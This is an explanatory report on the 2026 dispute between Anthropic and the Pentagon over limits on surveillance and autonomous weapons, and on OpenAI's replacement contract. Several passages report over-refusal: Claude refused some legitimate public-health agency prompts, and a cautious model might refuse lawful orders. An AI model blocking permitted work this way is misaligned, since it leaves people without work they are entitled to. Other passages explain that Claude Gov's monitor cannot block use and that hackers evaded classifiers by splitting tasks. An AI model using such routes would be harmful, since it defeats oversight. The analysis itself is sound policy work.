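US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic offers only to national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the ordinary one. By January 2026 this policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and collect some kinds of intelligence. It also allowed offensive cyber operations (breaking into or damaging an opponent's computers), which are similar to the work for which Anthropic had banned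 the GTG-1002 hackers.

The Pentagon's policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". A drone that chose a target and fired without anyone's approval would break the rule against autonomous warfare. Software that recommended targets for an officer to approve apparently would not, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each.

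Anthropic's surveillance rule protects only Americans, unlike Microsoft's, which covers civilians everywhere. If an American agency had used Claude to search the phone calls of an entire foreign population, as Unit 8200 reportedly did with Azure, Anthropic's rule would not have prohibited it.

### How the limits worked in Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, separate safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has much less protection. It includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot block anything or change the model's answers. According to the District Court, the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly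 see how the Pentagon used the model.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also restricted the two uses through safeguards built into its models. Training may make Claude Gov less likely to help with some requests, but the court mentioned no safeguard that would reliably stop either use.

The commercial version of Claude behaves differently. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The refusals hindered a legitimate government user, but they took effect without anyone having to report a breach.

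Anthropic also has no control over a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Any change requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before approving it for use, and which the Pentagon could reject.

If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. It could then have refused to supply the next model or gone to court, but the installed model would have kept working. Meta had a similar problem when Chinese military researchers used Llama 2. Anthropic had more leverage because it knew its customer and that customer wanted newer models.

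The Pentagon could probably have broken either rule without Anthropic noticing, yet it spent months trying to remove both. This suggests it expected its staff and contractors to obey the agreed terms. It may also have wanted to show other suppliers that it would not accept such terms.

Before the dispute, the Pentagon did not treat the rules as a danger. While the rules were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

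### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

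On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted the same position towards all its AI suppliers. In a strategy memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's order.

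Hegseth's main reason was speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. He also wanted the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which would make it more dependent on its suppliers' cooperation.

Amodei negotiated mostly by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to question the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

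Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon made no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. On 15 February Amodei tried to clear up what he saw as misunderstandings, telling Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the discussion of legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

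Michael may have had a conflict of interest. The Next Web cites reports by the Guardian and ProPublica that he held shares in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The published emails contain no evidence that the shares affected his position, which was also Hegseth's policy.

The court described the private talks as respectful, but both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against some uses of AI by democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

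Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would immediately name it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

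Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The designation would also have removed Claude from military systems, while the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying it. Both threats still pressured Anthropic to sign.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. If the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting operations. The company also said the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune (2026). Michael responded by publicly calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex", The Decoder reported.

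At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. But in the formal designation of 3 March, he cited a law with a narrower effect, which excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems.

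The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought they had been "within inches" of a deal that would have satisfied both sides. No deal followed, and in August Lin ruled that the government's main measures against Anthropic were unlawful.

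### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Language models make mistakes and sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk increases when they act with little supervision. A chatbot's error may be a wrong answer that the user can ignore, but a weapon with no human operator may attack civilians or the army's own soldiers before anyone can intervene.

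Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy" and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become critical too. But he argued that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight because they cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained soldiers do, and that the necessary safeguards do not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

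His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In the past, somebody had to connect these records, which limited how many people an agency could study closely. A capable AI model could connect them automatically for millions of people. Suppose an agency buys location data showing that a phone is at the same address every night, at a protest on Saturday and at a clinic on Monday. Each record may reveal little by itself, but together they can identify the phone's owner and reveal their politics and health.

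Amodei concluded that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore permit the surveillance he most wanted to prevent. Anthropic was also concerned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

If Claude became reliable enough and the Pentagon had suitable safeguards, Anthropic's stated reason for refusing to let Claude be used in autonomous weapons would largely disappear. But a more capable Claude would also make mass surveillance easier, which would strengthen Anthropic's objection to that use unless Congress changed the law.

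The Pentagon could reasonably reply that it was able to judge reliability itself. It tests every model before using it, has long experience with weapons and good reason to avoid any that might kill its own troops. But Anthropic knew more about how Claude fails, and Hegseth had written that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed about how much risk to accept as well as how reliable Claude was.

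The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (borzou, 2026, *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots*). If he was right, Anthropic's rule against such surveillance would have restricted the Pentagon very little and added little to existing law, so each side could fairly ask why the other cared so much about it.

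Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Parnell may have been thinking of wiretaps and searches without legal authority, while Amodei gave the example of data that agencies can lawfully buy. A contract clause on whether the Pentagon could use Claude to combine purchased records about Americans could have settled this. The clause would also have stayed the same if Congress or the courts later loosened the law, whereas "all lawful uses" would then have covered more.

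### The Pentagon's case for having the final say

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a person familiar with the discussions, reports Michael's argument that the government, not individual technology companies, should decide how the military uses AI. The best argument for this starts with the government's accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can restrict or stop funding a military programme, and courts can rule on whether it is legal. The public did not elect Amodei and cannot vote him out if he sets the wrong limits.

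This argument also does not depend on Anthropic's limits being bad. If the Pentagon accepted two sensible rules from Anthropic, other suppliers could ask for their own, and a future chief executive might object to defending a particular ally. The military would then have to plan operations around the opinions of several companies, and those opinions could change.

Hegseth's second objection was that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions. But if dozens of drones were approaching a warship too quickly for the crew to approve each shot, a commander could not wait for a software company to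 answer, and might not want to depend on its judgement even if it answered in time.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The drone example still shows that the policy's ban on lethal autonomous warfare may cover some defensive systems that most people would accept, and that the company and the commander may disagree about which ones. Clear exceptions in the contract would have worked better than a phone call.

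The Pentagon's most serious claim was that Anthropic might endanger American lives during an operation. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour if it thought one of its limits had been crossed. Anthropic could not do this, because it has no access to the installed models. By the time of the August ruling, the government had stopped relying on the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

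Weaker versions of the concern are more plausible. Anthropic could openly decline to supply newer models, leaving the military with an old one during a war. A model trained to be cautious might also refuse a legitimate order, as Claude had refused some of the health agency's prompts. Testing before installation makes such refusals less likely but cannot cover every situation.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reasons to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but they do not show that Anthropic has to be that supplier. Amodei had agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had offered to help replace Claude. A democratic government can decide to build a weapon, but that decision does not oblige every company to help.

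Refusal is harder to defend when a company is nearly irreplaceable, because the company can then limit what an elected government can do. Axios reported in March that some officials thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence, and that the military was using Claude extensively in its war with Iran. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. If those suppliers could do the same work, Anthropic's refusal could not have stopped the Pentagon from getting it done.

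The argument from democracy is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Manufacturers often specify conditions in which their products are unsafe, and the ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons is partly a warning of this kind. Anthropic set the surveillance limit because it thinks the law is inadequate, which is normally a matter for Congress. But Congress did not write the current rules with Claude in mind, and its inaction so far is little evidence that voters want AI to monitor them.

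### Venezuela and Minab

Two later disputes about military operations show how narrow Anthropic's limits are. In February 2026 journalists reported that the military had used Claude in the US intervention in Venezuela. Michael later accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of Claude during active military operations. He said an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a company that supplies software to the Pentagon.

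The court documents do not name the operation, though it was probably the one in Venezuela, or say whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ultimatum expired that the company had no objection to it. Michael himself wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" it.

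A responsible company should be able to ask what its product has done. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had few other ways to learn whether its limits were working. A commander might still find such questions alarming, since a supplier that asks about one operation may object to the next.

The other case was a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's limits.

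That fits the wording of the limits. The weapons rule concerns whether a person remains involved in choosing and attacking targets, not who dies, how carefully the person checks the target or whether the strike is lawful. If Claude had suggested the school as a target and an officer had approved it by mistake, the weapon would not have been fully autonomous.

The limits left the Pentagon free to use Claude in most of the ways an army might want to, which makes its complaint about a veto less convincing. This also weakens any claim that the limits made American warfare much more humane. They might have prevented some particularly dangerous uses, but they did little about mistakes by people who trusted Claude too much. Anthropic could not find out whether such a mistake had happened in Minab.

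### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of Anthropic's projected annual revenue, which was $14 billion before a rise that Parameter linked to the dispute, according to Parameter's figures. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so the income from the contract has presumably ended.

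The government's wider measures threatened much larger losses. Anthropic told the court that if the measures remained in force, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in showing serious harm, and nobody can tell how accurate its forecasts would have been, because Lin suspended the measures on 26 March.

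Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The Decoder reported that investors were pressing for the two sides to settle.

1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also reportedly abandoned plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic because of the dispute. The firm may have had other reasons, since officials had been attacking Anthropic's support for AI regulation for months. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would favour it.

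Demand for Claude rose after the refusal. Parameter reported that Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store rankings and that Anthropic's projected annual revenue increased from $14 billion to $19 billion. It attributed the ranking to a public backlash against OpenAI, which had quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The backlash plausibly explains a sudden rise in downloads, but it is a much less plausible explanation for an extra $5 billion in revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already nearly tripled in about half a year, from a little over $5 billion in September 2025, and might have kept growing as quickly without the dispute.

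The government later cited Anthropic's growth in April and June 2026 as evidence that the designation had not harmed the company's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because she had already suspended the measures by then. The figures are equally poor evidence that the refusal was profitable, since they do not show how many customers it attracted or drove away.

Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits is much better evidence of principled restraint than IBM's or Amazon's promises about facial recognition, which cost those companies very little. When Amodei refused, he knew that Anthropic might lose all its federal business and many of its other customers, and he could not have known that a court would intervene or that demand would rise. He could have avoided most of that risk by signing. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and a reputation for safety is indeed valuable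 to Anthropic. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and some employees and customers might have left if it had given in.

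## The contracts that replaced Anthropic's

On 27 February 2026, a few hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement reflected two of OpenAI's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). These principles sounded much like the limits that had just led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. Either the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, or the two companies meant different things by similar words.

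OpenAI already worked for the Pentagon on unclassified systems. On 9 February it had announced that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which has 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). It said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready.

### Three limits and "all lawful purposes"

OpenAI published extracts from the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which prohibit using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system that scores citizens. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", and the extracts tie each red line to existing rules.

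Under the weapons clause, OpenAI's models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and an appropriate level of human judgement but does not ban them, and the Pentagon can revise it. If Pentagon policy allowed a drone to choose its own targets, this clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing it. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap, because it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same rules.

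On surveillance, the Pentagon agreed to follow the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and several intelligence laws and its own directives. It also agreed not to use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the main difference between the companies is that Anthropic wanted explicit bans that would apply even if the government argued that a use was legal, whereas OpenAI accepted legality as the test.

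As rules, the original clauses added little to the law. OpenAI made a better argument about enforcement, claiming that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's, because other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's limits, which were purely contractual. If OpenAI can detect and stop forbidden uses, its rules might achieve more than Anthropic's even though they are weaker.

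### What the safeguards could catch

OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. This rules out a drone that carries OpenAI's model and keeps attacking after it loses contact with its base. OpenAI also said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, so models supplied under a cloud-only contract could not power them. That is doubtful, because a drone with a working data link could receive targets from a model in a distant data centre, and one model in a command centre could choose targets for many weapons. Using the cloud also does not guarantee that a supplier can see how its models are used. Anthropic's models also reached the Pentagon through cloud companies, and Anthropic could not read the prompts.

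The classifiers matter more. OpenAI says it runs and updates them itself, and that this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier might well stop a request to compile files on a list of American journalists, but it would do worse when the request does not reveal its purpose. An instruction to match two tables of device numbers looks the same whether the devices belong to Iranian officers or American protesters. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting their work into innocent-looking tasks. A classifier also cannot determine whether a Pentagon search is lawful, which is the test in OpenAI's contract.

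Outsiders do not know what the classifiers look for, whether they block answers or only flag them, or whether anyone at OpenAI can read the flags. It is also unclear what would happen if a classifier blocked a lawful request. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, but the Pentagon could reply that it had paid for all lawful uses.

The Pentagon has at least asked for a model that seldom refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained by The Intercept through a freedom of information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon requests a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a revision with the same number as this document on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal. OpenAI says the wording comes from an earlier draft and that the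 Pentagon removed it at OpenAI's request. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

OpenAI also promised to send engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They could notice things a classifier would miss, because they may hear what a project is for. But OpenAI has not said how many there will be or whether they can stop a project, and the Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. An engineer who discovered a breach might also be unable to tell colleagues without clearances, let alone the public. Microsoft has a similar problem with employees who hold Israeli clearances.

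OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and the main clause refers to "applicable law", which would normally mean the law at the time of use. *All Lawful Use*, a blog post by Astral Codex Ten on the contract, argues that a court would probably not read the words as OpenAI does. Later changes are a greater risk for policies than for laws, because the Pentagon needs Congress to change a law but, as Astral Codex Ten points out, can change its own policies whenever it likes. Another clause may settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

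OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It could carry out that threat more easily than Anthropic because it runs the service itself, while Anthropic could not have affected a model already installed. But OpenAI may be reluctant to do so after seeing how the government treated Anthropic for disagreeing with it.

### The amendment and the protests

Critics quickly identified the weakest point as the data about Americans that agencies can buy without a warrant. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported that legal experts doubted whether the law restricts large-scale analysis of this data. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told an X user that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to do such analysis. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reported that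 she was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations and searched them without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new wording under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the two sides had not yet signed the revision.

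OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI quoted do not contain this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

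The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also worried critics. Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' messages while watching foreigners, and call this "incidental" even when they know it will happen. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, files leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it did so routinely.

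The amendment did not satisfy everyone. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March because she disagreed with the agreement, according to 72news.ru's *Бывший министр армии США стал советником в OpenAI* (2026). On 6 March protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol. Claude's rise in Apple's App Store suggests some customers objected too. The criticism probably helped produce the amendment, but OpenAI kept the contract.

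### Location data under three sets of terms

To see the differences, suppose a military unit lawfully buys a month of location records for every phone in an American city and asks a model to list the people who attended a protest, with their home addresses and employers.

The limit that Anthropic insisted on would forbid this search, which covers a whole city of Americans, even though the purchase was legal. But Anthropic could not have seen the request, so the limit would have worked only if the unit obeyed it.

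Under OpenAI's original terms, the answer would have depended largely on Pentagon lawyers, who had approved purchases of location data before. The unit would have needed a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", but a suspicion that a foreign government had organised the protest might have been enough. The ban on "unconstrained" monitoring might not have stopped the search, because the unit could say it was constrained to one city and one month.

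OpenAI's amended terms forbid the search because they prohibit deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired data. They also omit the word "mass", so they appear to protect a single protester whom the unit wanted to follow, which Anthropic's limit apparently did not. The amended terms are weaker if the unit searches the same records for foreign agents and learns about thousands of Americans in the process.

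| Request, using lawfully bought records | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's original terms | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify everyone at a protest | Forbidden | Possibly allowed, if Pentagon lawyers approve | Forbidden |
| Follow one American for a month | Apparently not covered | Possibly allowed, if Pentagon lawyers approve | Forbidden |
| Search a whole city's phones for foreign agents | Unclear, but arguably mass surveillance | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, because any tracking of Americans is incidental |

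These readings are based on extracts, and other clauses could change them. But they suggest that the amendment was a real improvement. If it is in force, the Pentagon accepted a restriction on something its own lawyers had treated as legal, days after excluding Anthropic for insisting on such limits.

### Google, xAI and the government's standard terms

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but nobody has shown publicly that another company received them. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to classified use of its Grok model shortly before Anthropic was excluded, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon later in 2026. Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials until early July to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, so both companies'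 contracts probably contain it. It is unknown whether they also contain anything like OpenAI's amendment.

The secrecy comes partly from the type of contract. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and which it does not have to disclose on the government's spending website (Poulson, *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*). The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. But when Biddle (2026) described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, only one document, OpenAI's, concerned the newer classified work.

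The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft of 6 March would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred an AI system from refusing a task because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. A software company that sold agencies a tool built on Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even though it could not change Anthropic's terms.

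The GSA then dropped the licence from its June draft, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* note. It issued the final clause on 28 September, to take effect on 19 October. The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The override affects a usage limit only if the limit conflicts with the clause, and the licence was the part most likely to conflict.

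The final clause even gives suppliers a reason to keep some safeguards. A contractor must tell the government within seven days if a material change weakens a model's safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" terms, but the GSA proposed them in March and had withdrawn them by June, so the United States has no single rule for all its agencies.

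### How long it took to replace Claude

When Trump gave his order, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and officials told Axios that removing it would be complicated. They also doubted that Grok was an equivalent substitute. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six-month deadline for removing Claude ran out in late August.

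The Pentagon missed the deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work in Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

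On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement. In the BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline, several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that analysts used it there, which conflicts with Michael's account. Michael had an interest in saying the change had gone well, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included contractors. Both accounts could be partly true if most of Maven's users had moved and some had not. No outsider has confirmed that Claude is gone from every system.

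Replacing Claude therefore took just over seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed AI models were "not just plug and play" once an organisation had built them into its systems. The military had connected Claude to Maven, which gathers satellite images and drone footage, and officials often used the results in one-page briefs for their superiors. A new model needs approval for classified networks and must work with the same data, and analysts have to learn where it makes mistakes.

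A complaint reported by Vincent supports the idea that these connections matter as much as the model. An official said 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems, and blamed GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or read email.

But the difficulty of switching explains only part of the delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and few commanders would want to replace a working intelligence tool in the first weeks of a war. Anthropic's lawsuits may also have led some officials to wait. In peacetime, a determined buyer would probably need less than seven months, although Michael's staff had strong orders and plenty of money.

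The delay also did the Pentagon little harm, because it kept using Claude until the replacements were ready. Anthropic had offered to help with a smooth transition, so its refusal was never likely to leave the military without AI. The replacements seem to have taken over nearly all the ordinary work that Claude did. Outsiders can't tell whether another company has agreed to the two uses that Anthropic refused. OpenAI says it refuses them too, and neither Google, xAI nor the Pentagon has announced an agreement that allows either use.

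The next company to refuse the Pentagon will probably have less leverage. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon now uses several. If one supplier objects to a use, staff can switch to another model that is already installed and approved, perhaps within days.

### Whether OpenAI gained influence by signing

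OpenAI argues that it can do more good as a supplier than as a critic. In principles it published in July, OpenAI wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and that these institutions cannot govern powerful AI without access to it. If democracies refused these tools while authoritarian states used them, the balance of power could shift against human rights. A supplier can also explain a model's weaknesses to the officials who rely on it, and help auditors, courts and lawmakers oversee those officials. The 2025 contracts provided for some of this by scheduling AI companies to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting" about future models, according to The Intercept.

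The amendment of 2 March is OpenAI's best evidence, because a company that had walked away could not have added those words to a contract. OpenAI also used its position to tell the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the government did so anyway.

Critics can reply that the amendment owed much to people outside the company. OpenAI had accepted weaker terms on 27 February and improved them only after the public objected. It negotiated when the Pentagon had just lost its only supplier for classified work and badly wanted another, an advantage OpenAI no longer has. OpenAI may also have weakened Anthropic's position by signing within hours, because the Pentagon no longer needed to compromise. Altman reportedly told staff on 3 March that Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, which would leave the Pentagon free to ignore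 OpenAI's advice.

Some of OpenAI's limits have also become looser, or at least less absolute. OpenAI said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its July principles were consistent with the three red lines. But the principles do not require a person to approve each action by a weapon. People must set the type of target, the area and the time, and must remain accountable for the result. Suppose an officer authorises drones to attack any armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square for two hours, and the drones choose which ones. OpenAI would examine such a system closely but might support it. Anthropic's limit would forbid it, because the software both selects and attacks the targets.

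OpenAI's version could allow a warship to defend itself against a swarm of drones, the case that Anthropic's rule handled badly. But this version is hard to reconcile with a promise not to "direct autonomous weapons systems", which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported in November as OpenAI's position. In the same principles, OpenAI accepted that its visibility in very sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited", although in February it had said it could independently verify that nobody crossed its red lines.

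The Pentagon can also influence OpenAI through former officials who join the company. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary after long disagreements with Hegseth. His duties include helping OpenAI's developers understand what national security agencies need, according to 72news.ru. Such officials may know better than most people how to restrain a military programme, but OpenAI has also hired them to make its products more useful to the military.

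OpenAI says it supports laws on the most dangerous military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such laws would also bind Google and xAI, and would not depend on Altman's relationship with Hegseth. But in late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which military uses OpenAI wanted Congress to restrict.

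## Whether a government may penalise a supplier for its limits

By the time the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, two federal courts had reached different conclusions about its treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the government had unlawfully punished the company. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one of the Pentagon's measures by two votes to one. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but they had to decide whether it could also stop other companies from using Claude, which would make refusing the Pentagon much more expensive.

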